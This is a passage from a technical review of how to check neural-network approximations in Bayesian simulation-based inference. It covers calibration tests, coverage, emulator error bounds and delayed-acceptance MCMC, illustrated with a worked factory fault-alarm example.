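Users normally cannot calculate these divergences because they don't know the posterior. Many instead estimate the variance from the weights they have drawn and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the weights will probably pass this test by some sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. That sample size is astronomically large, so the proof matters mainly in principle, but the test also failed in a practical example. The proposal was 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target was 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The estimated error stayed fairly small in runs of up to a million draws, even when the actual error was much larger.

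They suggest averaging the heaviest draw's share of the total weight over repeated runs, and accepting the sample size if the average is below, say, 1%. This worked better on the coins, but they also give a counterexample. Suppose a proposal chooses uniformly among a million states, one of which holds half the posterior probability while the others share the rest equally. A run of 1,000 draws has a 99.9% chance of missing that state. If it does, all the weights are equal, and the heaviest draw holds only 0.1% of the total.

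### Does weighting contain an opaque proposal?

Importance weights correct an opaque proposal network's errors only in the regions its draws reach. In those regions, the errors mean more draws are needed, but the weighted answer still approaches the one the model implies. If the network misses a region, the answer can be wrong, and the weights may not show it. The system's conclusions can therefore fail to follow from a readable model, just as they can with an uncorrected inference network.

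A person can trace the weight of any draw to the model's probabilities, but cannot see why the network proposed that state rather than another. They therefore cannot tell in advance which data will cause the network to miss a region.

A readable model partly solves this problem. An inspector can list the hidden states that would cause harm if missed and compute their joint probabilities directly, whatever the network proposes. For the factory, the list has one entry, with joint probability 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, so the reported fault probability of 0 is wrong. Nobody can write a complete list for a simulator with 25,000 hidden variables, so the answer still depends partly on an unreadable network.

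## Checking a network whose answer is used without correction

Importance weights and MCMC both need the joint probability p(x, z), which many simulators cannot compute. An epidemic simulator can turn an infection rate into case numbers, but the probability of one particular series of case numbers is a sum over every chain of infections that could have led to it. PyProb avoids this sum by inferring each random choice inside the simulator, which requires control over the simulator's random numbers. The weights also need the density q(z | x), which some networks do not provide. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for amortized inference that includes one such family, consistency models, which produce draws but no density. Some developers could compute the weights but leave them out to save time. Without either correction, anyone who acts on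 the network's answer has to rely on separate checks.

### Neural posterior estimation

Neural posterior estimation is the usual way to get such an answer. Developers draw hidden states from the prior and simulate data from each. As with DINGO, they train a network q(z | x) to give high average log probability to the state that produced each dataset. They then take the network's output for the real data as the posterior.

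In the factory example, about 585 of 10,000 simulated shifts have an alarm, and about 90 of those also have a fault. The average log probability is highest when the network outputs the model's posterior probability of a fault after an alarm, 90 / 585 = 0.154. Training can reach this value without anyone computing a likelihood, but the result depends on having enough simulations, a flexible enough network and an optimizer that finds the best settings. The output looks the same whether or not these conditions hold.

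### Ranking the true value

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests the network on simulated data, for which the true hidden state is known. Let z be the difference between a bearing's temperature and its normal value, scaled so that its prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A sensor reading x is z plus noise, which also has standard deviation 1. The posterior for z given x then has mean x / 2 and standard deviation of about 0.71.

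In one round of the test, the program draws z = 0.8 from the prior and simulates a reading of 1.4. The network is given only the reading and returns three draws, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.3. One of them is below the true value, so the rank is 1. If the network returns the exact posterior, the true value and the three draws all come from the same distribution given the reading. The true value is then equally likely to be the smallest, second, third or largest of the four, so over many rounds the ranks 0 to 3 should be equally common.

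| Draws below the true value | Exact posterior | Half the correct spread | Prior returned every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | 25% |

Too many ranks at both ends mean the network is overconfident, and too many at one end mean its answers are biased in one direction.

The last column shows that a network can pass the test perfectly by ignoring the data and always returning the prior. In the factory, such a network reports a 1% chance of a fault on every shift, and 1% of shifts have one. If the fault rate were 5%, it would report 5% even after an alarm, when the model implies 48.6%, and the machine would keep running when it should stop.

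Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, therefore also compare the network's estimates with the true parameters, which exposes a network that has learned nothing from the data. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, recommend ranking both the values and the likelihood of the data under each value. In the bearing example, the true value fits the reading better than a draw from the prior does 70% of the time. With draws from an exact posterior, the rate would be 50%, so ranking the likelihoods catches the failure. This check needs a likelihood or some other quantity that compares the hidden state with the data.

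### Counting how often the truth is inside

Expected coverage is how often the network's 95% region contains the true value, averaged over simulated data. For the network with half the correct spread, it is 67% instead of 95%. A network that always returns the prior passes this test, even though it ignores the data.

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) argues that coverage matters more to scientists than closeness to the exact posterior, because a region that is too small can rule out the true value, while one that is too large only fails to rule out some wrong values. In the paper's illustration, a standard measure of closeness gives an overconfident approximation and an overcautious one the same score, since both are equally easy to tell apart from the true posterior.

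The study tested seven algorithms on seven problems, ranging from a toy example to stellar streams and black-hole mergers, with at most three unknowns to infer. Training used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. For the amortized methods, coverage was measured on at least 5,000 new simulated datasets. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Training on fewer simulations made the overconfidence worse, but training on more did not guarantee that it went away.

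The methods that fit one dataset at a time did worse than the amortized ones. Several of these single-dataset methods work in rounds and concentrate new simulations where the current answer puts most probability. Hermans and colleagues suggest that a region wrongly excluded in one round gets few simulations in the next, which reinforces the error. Checking these methods also takes a lot of computation, because each test dataset requires a new fit. Even with only 300 test datasets, evaluating one such method took around 2,800 processor days, compared with 200 for an amortized method.

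Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network did, although the average could still be overconfident. Another fix is to relabel the regions. For the network with half the correct spread, the region labeled 99.99% gives 95% coverage.

The study's ranking of methods is now mainly of historical interest. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) revisits the study and notes that score-based networks and other newer types entered the field later. It keeps the study's main position that perfect approximations are out of reach and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal. Later work has focused more on whether the answer for a particular dataset is accurate, which coverage does not establish.

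### Good on average, wrong on the case at hand

The alarm is silent on 94% of shifts. Suppose a network also estimates the bearing temperature, and its 90% regions contain the true temperature on 91% of silent shifts but only 74% of shifts with an alarm. Average coverage is still the correct 90%, because slightly high coverage on silent shifts offsets a serious failure on the shifts that matter. Relabelling the regions with their average coverage would not change anything, since they are already labelled 90%.

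Limited networks are likely to fail in this way, because training rewards accuracy on common data more than on rare data. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that human judgement has the same problem. Psychologists have long observed that people often give too little weight to new evidence or to what was likely beforehand. In the factory, someone who gave the 1% fault rate half its proper weight on the log-odds scale would put the chance of a fault after an alarm at 64%, while someone who instead gave the alarm half its proper weight would put it at 4%.

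Dasgupta and colleagues attribute both errors to a learned inference procedure with limited capacity, which becomes most accurate on the kinds of question it is used for most often. They report an experiment in which changing the mix of questions systematically changed how much people underreacted to the evidence or to the prior. On this account, we can infer something about the questions a person has practised on from their errors, and the same should hold for a network and the simulations it was trained on.

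#### Posterior SBC

Säilynoja and colleagues move the calibration test to the neighbourhood of the real data:

1. Draw a hidden state from the network's posterior for the real data.
2. Simulate a second dataset from that hidden state.
3. Give the network both datasets together, and rank the hidden state from step 1 among its new draws.

If the posteriors are exact, all ranks are again equally common, because updating on two datasets in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. The network has to accept the larger input, so developers must plan for this when they train it. Once the network is trained, the whole test takes seconds.

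Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of decision-making that combine behaviour with brain measurements. Both networks passed ordinary SBC. On two real datasets, however, posterior SBC showed severe miscalibration in one model for the average time the brain takes to encode what a person sees. The other model had only minor problems, and only on one dataset.

The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. For a model of hare and lynx populations, this time fitted with MCMC, ordinary SBC found a problem, but posterior SBC using historical pelt records did not. The problem came from parameter values that the prior allowed but the records made implausible.

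Posterior SBC is less sensitive than it may seem, because the hidden states in step 1 come from the network's own posterior. If the bearing network gives half the correct spread for one reading and also for two, those hidden states are already too narrowly spread. Its 95% regions then contain the truth 83% of the time in posterior SBC, compared with 67% in the ordinary test.

Posterior SBC misses some errors completely. Suppose the developers trained the factory network with a fault rate of 7.7%, and an engineer later corrected the rate in the model to 1% without retraining the network. After an alarm, the network outputs a fault probability of 0.60. Posterior SBC then draws a fault 60% of the time and simulates a second reading using the alarm probabilities, which are unchanged. The network updates correctly from 0.60, so its answers are consistent and the test passes. An outdated network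 can therefore stay consistent when it receives more data, which Säilynoja and colleagues think very unlikely for a biased method. Ordinary SBC with the corrected model would catch the error, since only 15.4% of simulated alarms would come with a fault.

### Comparing predictions with the data

A posterior predictive check simulates new data from the hidden states that the network returns and compares them with the real data. It can reveal that the model cannot produce data resembling the sensor recordings, but it is a much weaker test of the network.

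After an alarm, the network's posterior of 0.60 implies that a second reading from the same machine would set off the alarm with probability 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 56%. The exact posterior of 0.154 implies 18%. The alarm did sound, so the wrong answer appears to fit the data better. The check uses the same alarm twice, first to infer the hidden state and then to judge the inference, and Säilynoja and colleagues warn that this can make the result too optimistic. The check also does not use the 1% fault rate, which is the number the network got wrong.

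### When the real data do not come from the model

SBC and coverage tests use simulated data, so they can't show how well the network handles data that the simulator would never produce. Real data may be of this kind when the generative model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match the process that produced the data.

Kühmichel and colleagues point out that MCMC, if it has converged, returns the posterior of the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. A network, they note, may instead return an answer that reflects its training data and architecture and does not follow from the model by Bayes' rule.

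Suppose a loose wire makes the bearing sensor read 30. The model's posterior then has mean 15 and standard deviation 0.71. That is absurd, but anyone can derive it from the model and see that it happens because the model doesn't allow for a broken sensor. The network was trained on simulated readings, almost all between −5 and 5, so nothing constrained its answer at 30. It might return 15, 3 or −40, and even someone who had read the whole model couldn't predict which.

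#### Remedies and what they aim for

A remedy can aim to bring the network back to the model's posterior, or to find the truth even though the model is wrong. Self-consistency training is closest to the first aim. If the network returned the exact posterior, every importance weight would equal the evidence. In the factory example, the two weights are 0.015 and 0.124, when both should be 0.0585. Training penalizes such differences on real data. It requires a likelihood, or a network that approximates one, but not the true hidden state.

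Another approach adapts the summaries, the short list of numbers into which many inference networks first compress the data. An extra penalty in training pushes the summaries of real and simulated data toward the same distribution, so that the rest of the network receives inputs similar to those it was trained on. The compression may then discard differences that carried information about the hidden state.

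A learned error model adds a step to the generative model, between the simulator's output and the recorded data. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) uses Gaussian noise for this step, and the program learns the noise's size and direction from real data. The noise can be the same everywhere or depend on the hidden state. An older approach fixes the form of the noise in advance.

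O'Callaghan and colleagues compared these approaches on four problems, using 100,000 simulations and, for the methods that learn from real data, 10,000 observations without known parameters. In the first problem, the observed tumours lacked cells in their cores. In the second, 5% of weekend infections appeared in Monday's figures. In the third, the pendulum data had 20% noise when the simulator assumed 5%. In the fourth, the stars came from a different population than the prior described. The table gives the average difference between actual and nominal coverage. Negative values mean overconfidence, and regions that never contained the true parameters would score about −0.5.

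| Method | Tumour cells | Epidemic | Pendulum | Star spectra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.29 |
| Self-consistency | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.49 |
| Adapted summaries | −0.44 | −0.48 | −0.39 | −0.24 |
| Fixed error model | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| Learned error model | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The learned model in the last row lets the noise depend on the hidden state. It did best overall, although its regions for the pendulum were clearly too wide. For the epidemic, it raised the average log density at the true parameters from −6.0 to 1.3, while adapted summaries lowered it to −34.6. Adapted summaries helped with the star spectra, however, raising the same measure from −8.2 to −1.1. Self-consistency gave the most accurate point estimates for the pendulum despite its poor coverage.

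This comparison comes from the developers of the winning method, and it scores every method against the true parameters. That puts self-consistency at a disadvantage, because a network that perfectly reproduced the posterior of a wrong model would score badly. The benchmark does not measure how close each network came to the model's own posterior, which someone tracing a conclusion back to the model needs to know.

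Predictive checks would have been misleading. For the pendulum, the network with no remedy was badly overconfident, yet its simulated data were closer to the observations (average distance 0.13) than those from the learned error model (0.17).

A learned error model helps a reader by showing which features of the data the simulator gets wrong. But someone has to choose what kind of error it can represent, and the data cannot always confirm that choice. Suppose real bearing readings have a variance of 5, but the model predicts 2. If the extra variance is sensor noise, a reading of 3 implies an average temperature difference of 0.6. If the bearings themselves vary more than the prior allows, the same reading implies 2.4. Both explanations fit the readings equally well. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that every method without known parameters depends on such an assumption. Their method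 gave poor coverage when it had very few real observations, and was slightly too cautious when the simulator was correct.

### Accept, reweight or run MCMC

If the likelihood is computable, nobody has to choose between trusting the network everywhere and running MCMC everywhere. Li and colleagues turn the choice into a procedure. Before using the network on real data, they require it to pass SBC and the comparison with true parameters. Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps:

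1. Summarize the dataset and measure its distance from the average simulated dataset, allowing for how much the summaries normally vary. If the distance is within the range of the closest 95% of simulated datasets, accept the network's draws.
2. Otherwise, apply importance weights to the draws, with some smoothing of the largest weights. Accept the result if Pareto k-hat is at most 0.7.
3. Otherwise, run MCMC with many short chains that start from the network's draws. Accept the result if the chains agree closely enough. If they do not, run them for longer or revise the model.

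They tried this on four problems: the distribution of extreme values, a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, the responses of mice to visual stimuli of varying strength, and human decision times. The last two used real data.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted directly | Accepted after weighting | Accepted after MCMC | Unresolved | Speedup over MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% | 5 times |
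| Regression | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% | 120 times |
| Mouse responses | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 60 times |
| Decision times | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 15 times |

The speedups are approximate and include training. For the extreme values, Li and colleagues generated test data from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, so only about half passed the first step. The regression data came from the model itself, so the 4.8% that failed are the false alarms expected from a 5% cutoff.

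Step 1 is the weak point because it accepts most of the answers without comparing them with the model. It measures whether the data are familiar, and a network can be wrong about familiar data. In the factory, alarms occur on 5.85% of simulated shifts, just often enough to pass the 5% cutoff, so the procedure would accept the network's 0.60. The dataset would never reach step 2, which would have corrected the answer to 0.154. SBC before deployment should catch an error this large if the test includes enough alarms. Li and colleagues found real examples of datasets that had poor posteriors despite a small distance.

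They suggest sending every dataset to step 2 when accuracy is critical or the likelihood is quick to compute. Weighting the 1,502 decision-time datasets that failed step 1 took 47 minutes. At that rate, weighting all 15,000 would take about 8 hours, compared with an estimated 193 hours to run MCMC on all of them. For a readable model with a computable likelihood, that is a modest amount of time to check every answer against the model, although weighting can still miss regions that the network never proposes.

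Steps 2 and 3 cannot be used when the simulator's likelihood cannot be computed. The developers then have no reliable fallback for a dataset that fails the distance test, unless they train another network to approximate the likelihood.

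## Neural likelihoods and emulators in place of the simulator

MCMC and importance sampling need a likelihood for every hidden state they evaluate. If the simulator cannot compute one, or takes hours to compute one, developers can train a surrogate on simulator runs and use its likelihoods instead. Both methods then work, but any error in the surrogate becomes part of the model.

### What the network learns

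Neural likelihood estimation trains a network q(x | z) to give the probability of the data for each hidden state. Developers choose n hidden states, simulate data from each, and maximize the average log probability of the simulated data:

(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | zᵢ)

Neural likelihood estimation trains a network to predict x from z, the reverse of neural posterior estimation. In the factory, 10,000 simulated shifts without a fault would include about 500 alarms, so the network should ideally output 0.05 as the probability of an alarm when there is no fault. The program multiplies the network's likelihood by the prior and usually runs MCMC on the product. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned likelihood works with different priors without retraining. If an engineer raises the fault rate from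 1% to 5%, the program can use the same network to compute the correct new posterior of 0.486, provided the network is accurate.

Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier. Half of its training pairs (z, x) come from the same simulator run, and the other half combine data from one run with a hidden state from another. The network's output d(z, x) is the estimated probability that a pair is genuine, and training maximizes:

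average of log d over genuine pairs + average of log(1 − d) over mixed pairs

At the optimum, d / (1 − d) equals p(x | z) / p(x), the likelihood divided by the evidence. For a fault and an alarm, this ratio is 0.9 / 0.0585 = 15.4, and multiplying it by the prior of 0.01 gives the posterior of 0.154.

An emulator f predicts the simulator's output itself, such as a temperature curve. If the simulator G always gives the same output for the same input, training typically minimizes the average squared error:

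(1/n) Σ ‖f(zᵢ) − G(zᵢ)‖²

With an emulator, a person still writes the likelihood, often by stating that a measurement equals the output plus Gaussian noise of a given size. This leaves more of the model readable than the other two methods do.

Some emulators instead predict the log-likelihood of one particular dataset, which is a single number. In *Normalizing Flow Regression for Bayesian Inference with Offline Likelihood Evaluations*, Li, Huggins and colleagues (2025) note that such a surrogate usually does not provide a valid probability distribution, so developers still have to run MCMC or variational inference on it. They also warn against training with plain squared error, because the log-likelihood falls towards minus infinity for nearly impossible states, and training would concentrate on these states even though they hardly matter. Their method only requires predictions for those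 states to stay below a cutoff.

### Time saved

*Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (Roberts, Dietze and Huggins, 2026) reports that MCMC often needs between 100,000 and 10 million evaluations, run one after another. At an hour per simulation, even 100,000 would take about 11 years. Training a surrogate may take fewer simulations, and they can run in parallel. But neural likelihoods and ratios still need many, which limits their use with very slow simulators.

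Cosmologists face this problem when they study the radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe. Bevins, Gessey-Jones and Handley (2025), in *On the accuracy of posterior recovery with neural network emulators*, report that the more detailed simulators take hours to run for each set of parameters, so inference is infeasible without an emulator.

*Deep Probabilistic Surrogate Networks for Universal Simulator Approximation* (Munk, Baydin and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural surrogate for a simulator of how composite aircraft parts heat up as they cure. The simulator completed 0.4 runs per second and the surrogate 10.7, a 26.8-fold speedup. During inference, the surrogate's rate fell to 4.2 runs per second, a 10.5-fold speedup, because the inference software added its own delay.

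### The posterior of a different model

Suppose the factory's alarm probabilities come from a slow simulator of the machine's vibrations and the alarm circuit. The documentation describes that simulator, which gives a false alarm a probability of 0.05. The control system instead uses a surrogate that gives 0.02, and everything else is correct.

| | Simulator | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an alarm if there is no fault | 0.05 | 0.02 |
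| Evidence for an alarm | 0.0585 | 0.0288 |
| Probability of a fault after an alarm | 0.154 | 0.3125 |
| Action | Run | Stop |
| Sample efficiency if a network proposes faults with probability 0.60 | 55% | 74% |

The posterior crosses the 0.25 threshold, so the machine stops. Someone who correctly applied Bayes' rule to the documented equations would have wrongly predicted that it would keep running, because the program no longer evaluates those equations.

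Importance weights and MCMC do not correct the surrogate's error, because they converge to the posterior of whichever model supplies p(x, z), which here is exactly 0.3125. Efficiency rises from 55% to 74%, because the surrogate's wrong posterior is closer to the proposal network's wrong answer. An inspector who replaces the proposal network with an exact sum, but computes that sum from the surrogate, will also get 0.3125. To find the error, the inspector has to check the surrogate against the simulator.

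Such an error can easily arise when there are few simulations. A set of 100 simulated shifts without a fault has a 12% chance of containing two alarms or fewer. A network that matched those frequencies would estimate the probability of a false alarm at 0.02 or less, and any estimate below 0.027 leads to stopping the machine.

### Small errors over many observations

The surrogate's error for a single alarm is large, but much smaller errors can matter when a program combines many observations, because the log-likelihoods of independent observations add. Suppose a surrogate overstates the log-likelihood ratio between "fault" and "no fault" by 0.01 nats for each vibration reading, an error of about 1% in the likelihood ratio. Over 1,000 readings the error adds up to 10 nats, which multiplies the odds of a fault by about 22,000. If the readings were uninformative, the probability of a fault should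 stay at 1%, but the program would compute 99.6%.

This happens only if the errors have the same sign. If they were independent, averaged zero and had a typical size of 0.01 nats, their sum would typically be about 0.3 nats, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1.4. A test that reports only the average size of the errors can't distinguish the two cases.

With a biased emulator, more data can also shrink the posterior standard deviation without reducing the error in the estimate. In the bearing example, the prior and the sensor noise both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an emulator predicts every reading 0.2 too high. After one reading, the estimated temperature is 0.1 too low, which is small next to the posterior standard deviation of 0.71. After 100 readings, the estimate is 0.2 too low, which is twice the posterior standard deviation of 0.10.

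Bevins and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. For a model that is roughly linear near the posterior, with a broad prior, N data points, independent Gaussian noise of size σ and an emulator error that varies slowly with the parameters, the divergence from the correct posterior to the emulated one is at most:

(N / 2) · (emulator error / σ)²

Here the emulator error is the root mean square over the data points. To guarantee a divergence below 1 nat, this error must be less than 14% of the noise for 100 data points and less than 4.5% for 1,000. The bearing emulator's error is 20% of the noise, so the limit for 100 readings is 2 nats, and the actual divergence is 1.98. The divergence is close to the limit because a constant error in the readings has the same effect as a change in temperature. An error that no change in the hidden variables could reproduce would hardly move the posterior.

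### Measuring the effect on a posterior

Bevins and colleagues tested the limit on ARES, a simpler simulator of the hydrogen signal that takes seconds per run, so they could also do the inference without an emulator. They trained a neural emulator on 24,000 simulations and tested it on 2,000 new ones. Its average error was 0.99 millikelvin (mK), but 5% of the errors exceeded 3.14 mK and the worst was 26 mK. They inferred eight parameters from one simulated signal at four noise levels, using the simulator and the emulator separately.

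| Noise (mK) | Limit from the average error (nats) | Estimated divergence (nats) | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.60 | 0.25 | 0 to 4.70 |
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 4.07 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 1.71 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.06 to 1.86 |

At 5 mK, the largest shift in any parameter's mean was 0.69 posterior standard deviations, and the average shift was 0.33. At 250 mK, the average was 0.04. Bevins and colleagues conclude that an emulator can recover accurate posteriors even if its error is about 20% of the noise.

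The result is encouraging at the 25 mK expected of a real instrument, but the evidence at 5 mK is weaker. If a posterior is Gaussian, a 95% region shifted by 0.69 standard deviations contains only 89% of the correct probability. The estimated divergences are also very uncertain, partly because Bevins and colleagues used further neural networks to compute them. A divergence far below the 9.60 limit is still plausible. The signal had 490 data points and eight parameters, so if the emulator's error pointed in a random direction, only about 8/490 of the squared error would affect the posterior, giving a divergence of 0.16 nats.

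The study was partly a reply to Dorigo Jones and colleagues (2023), who had found biased posteriors when the average emulator error was only 5% of the noise. They had switched off some recommended preparation of the training data and included a second kind of observation, so the two results are hard to compare. Bevins had also helped develop the emulator software that they questioned.

Ignoring an emulator's error can affect some parameters more than others. *KiDS-1000* (2026) used an emulator to analyse real data on how gravity distorts the images of distant galaxies. When the analysis ignored the emulator's error, its conclusions about cosmology stayed consistent, but its estimate of baryonic feedback (the effect of processes such as gas outflows on the distribution of matter) became far more precise. Much of that precision was unjustified because the emulator's error was still present.

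### Whether the hidden steps survive

A neural likelihood for the particle simulator Sherpa would return only the probability of a detector reading, without a record of the random choices that a physicist can look up in a full run. An ordinary emulator returns only the outputs it was trained to predict and omits any other intermediate quantities.

Replacing only the slow part of the simulator keeps more of the record. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021) points out that such a partial surrogate can be smaller and more stable, and that the rest of the simulator keeps its structural knowledge. In the factory, a network could replace the vibration calculation and leave the alarm circuit as written code.

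Munk and colleagues go further and train a surrogate to imitate each random choice the simulator makes. They record complete runs as sequences of values, each with an address that identifies the place in the program where the choice was made. At each step, the surrogate:

1. predicts the probability distribution of the current value from everything so far;
2. draws a value from it, or receives one from the inference network;
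3. predicts which address comes next, and stops if that is the end of the program.

Training maximizes the average log probability that the surrogate gives to the recorded runs, which minimizes the divergence from the simulator's distribution over runs to the surrogate's. The surrogate uses the same addresses as the simulator, so an inference network trained for the simulator also works with the surrogate, unchanged.

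For the aircraft parts, Munk and colleagues inferred the hidden quantity, the temperature 30 mm inside the material, from the air temperature and the temperature at the bottom surface of the tool. The internal temperature matters for safety because the material must get hot enough to cure without degrading. The table gives the average inferred temperature for three sets of observations, which they simulated with settings below, at and above normal.

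| Method | Low settings | Normal settings | High settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, proposals from the prior | 204.90 °C | 204.46 °C | 203.82 °C |
| Simulator, proposals from the network | 204.94 °C | 204.44 °C | 203.84 °C |
| Surrogate, proposals from the network | 204.87 °C | 204.31 °C | 204.02 °C |

The largest error is about 0.2 °C, small compared with a manufacturing tolerance of a few degrees. But between normal and high settings, the simulator's answer falls by 0.64 °C and the surrogate's by only 0.29 °C. The last figure is based on 121 effective draws out of 15,000, so some of the difference may be chance.

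A person can read every intermediate temperature in a run of this surrogate but cannot check why one follows from another, because a network has replaced the heat equation. The surrogate can also only move between addresses that followed each other in a training run, so it gives zero probability to a rare branch of the program that never occurred in training.

### Running the simulator where the posterior lies

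Developers usually test a surrogate on simulations left out of its training. These simulations should also not be used to decide when to stop training, a rule that Bevins and colleagues say several earlier studies broke. Even a properly separate test set can be misleading if it covers the whole prior. Roberts and colleagues warn that the posterior often occupies a small, unknown part of that range, and an emulator that is accurate on average may be inaccurate there.

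An emulator's accuracy varies across its parameter range. *CSST Cosmological Emulator I* (2025) reports errors below 1% near the standard cosmological model and larger ones far from it. The emulator is therefore accurate enough for data that agree with the standard model, but less reliable for data that favor a model far from it.

Developers can remedy this by drawing hidden states from the surrogate's posterior and running the simulator on them. In the factory, most of these draws would be "no fault". Simulating 1,000 such shifts would produce about 50 alarms where the surrogate predicts 20, a gap far too large to be chance. Developers can then add the new runs to the training set, retrain and repeat. They should also include some states outside the posterior, because the surrogate may have wrongly ruled them out.

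Another test checks whether the emulator biases the inferred parameters. *Cubic Galileon Gravity on Nonlinear Scales with Hi-COLA for LSST Year 1* (2026), which tests an emulator for a modified theory of gravity, infers parameters from simulated data with known parameter values and treats any offset as bias from the emulator. The simulated data must come from the simulator, since data generated by the emulator would share its errors. The project also has to check the simulator its emulator learned from, which is faster and less detailed to save time, because matching it perfectly would still not reproduce the full calculation.

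### Adding the surrogate's error to the likelihood

If developers know how large the emulator's errors are, they can treat them as extra noise. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the variance in the likelihood is the instrument's variance plus the emulator's. This widens the posterior, and sometimes the emulator's variance is the larger of the two. In *Cosmological constraints from the Minkowski functionals of the BOSS CMASS galaxy sample* (2025), the emulator's error in one measure of how galaxies cluster made up most of the total error on small scales.

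Treating shared errors as independent makes the posterior too narrow. The bearing emulator is 0.2 too high on all 100 readings. Adding a variance of 0.04 to each reading separately leaves the posterior standard deviation at 0.10, so the estimate is still about two standard deviations off. If the likelihood treats the error as common to all the readings, the standard deviation becomes 0.22, and the estimate is within one standard deviation of the correct value.

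*KiDS-1000* acknowledges that its corrections leave out such correlations and use an average error, although accuracy falls with distance from the training simulations. *Euclid* (2025) used 2,200 differences between predicted and true values to compute a full covariance matrix, which can represent errors shared between data points.

Developers can also train several surrogates and compare the posteriors. Suppose three equally plausible surrogates put the probability of a false alarm at 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The posterior probability of a fault is then 0.313, 0.154 or 0.102. Averaging the surrogates first gives 0.154 and hides the disagreement, even though 0.313 is high enough to justify stopping the machine. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026), in *Propagating Surrogate Uncertainty in Bayesian Inverse Problems*, recommend averaging the posteriors instead, which gives 0.189 here.

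A common shortcut averages the joint probabilities before normalizing them. With a surrogate for the log-likelihood, this can make the posterior favour states simply because the surrogate is unreliable there. If the surrogate's uncertainty at some state is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the shortcut multiplies the joint probability there by e^(9/2), or about 90.

### Delayed acceptance

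Delayed-acceptance MCMC uses the surrogate to reject poor proposals cheaply but lets the simulator decide on the rest. With a proposal rule that is equally likely to suggest a move in either direction, each step works as follows:

1. Propose a move from the current state z to a new state z′. Compute r_s, the ratio of the joint probability at z′ to that at z, using the surrogate.
2. Continue with probability min(1, r_s). Otherwise stay at z without running the simulator.
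3. Run the simulator at z′ and compute the same ratio, r, with its likelihood. Move with probability min(1, r / r_s).

Suppose every proposal in the factory example switches between "fault" and "no fault". At "no fault", the surrogate's ratio is 0.0090 / 0.0198 = 0.45, so 45% of proposals reach the simulator. The simulator's ratio is 0.0090 / 0.0495 = 0.18, so 0.18 / 0.45 = 40% of those are accepted. The walk therefore moves to "fault" on 18% of steps from "no fault", and from "fault" it always moves back. In the long run it spends 15.4% of its time at "fault", which matches the simulator's posterior probability of a fault rather than the surrogate's 31.25%.

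The simulator runs on 54% of steps here, so the saving in computation is modest. It is larger in problems where most proposals are poor and the surrogate rejects them. Developers can also run MCMC on the surrogate alone, then weight a sample of its draws by the simulator's likelihood divided by the surrogate's. These simulator runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel.

Both methods need a simulator with a slow but computable likelihood. If the simulator can only provide an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, MCMC can still target the correct posterior, but Roberts and colleagues note that it performs poorly when the estimates vary widely. Delayed acceptance can also fail in practice if the surrogate wrongly rules out a state. If the surrogate gave an alarm a probability of one in a million when there is a fault, the walk would take about two million steps on average before it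 first ran the simulator on "fault".

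## Readable graphs whose probabilities are computed by neural networks

Developers can find a surrogate's errors by comparing it with the simulator it replaces, but often there is no simulator. For example, an engineer may know that load affects the chance of a fault but have no formula for it, and so train a network on past records. The model then uses the network's output as one of its probabilities.

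### One network per variable

The design starts with a directed graph. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause, or parent, of the second. A person usually draws the graph, although an algorithm can propose one from data. The joint probability is a product with one factor per variable:

p(v₁, …, v_K) = Π p(v_k | parents of v_k)

A neural network can supply any of these factors, as Ou (2019) explains in *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models*. The network takes the values of a variable's parents and returns the parameters of that variable's distribution, such as a probability or a mean and a spread.

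Suppose the factory's graph is load → fault → alarm. The alarm probabilities are still the written 0.9 and 0.05, but a network computes the fault probability from the load. It returns 0.5% at low load and 2.5% at high load, and a quarter of shifts have high load, so the average is still 1%. After an alarm, Bayes' rule gives a fault probability of 8.3% at low load and 31.6% at high load. The threshold is 0.25, so the machine keeps running at low load and stops at high load. Someone who has read only the graph knows that load may matter, but can't predict either action.

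### Three designs and their readable parts

*Composing graphical models with neural networks for structured representations and fast inference* (Johnson, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2016) describes a design called a structured variational autoencoder. In one example, the design is used to model video of a mouse. In each frame the mouse is in one of several discrete states, meant to match actions such as darting or grooming. Each frame also has a short list of hidden numbers, which a neural network turns into an image. To get the next frame's numbers, the model multiplies the current ones by a matrix specific to the state and adds noise.

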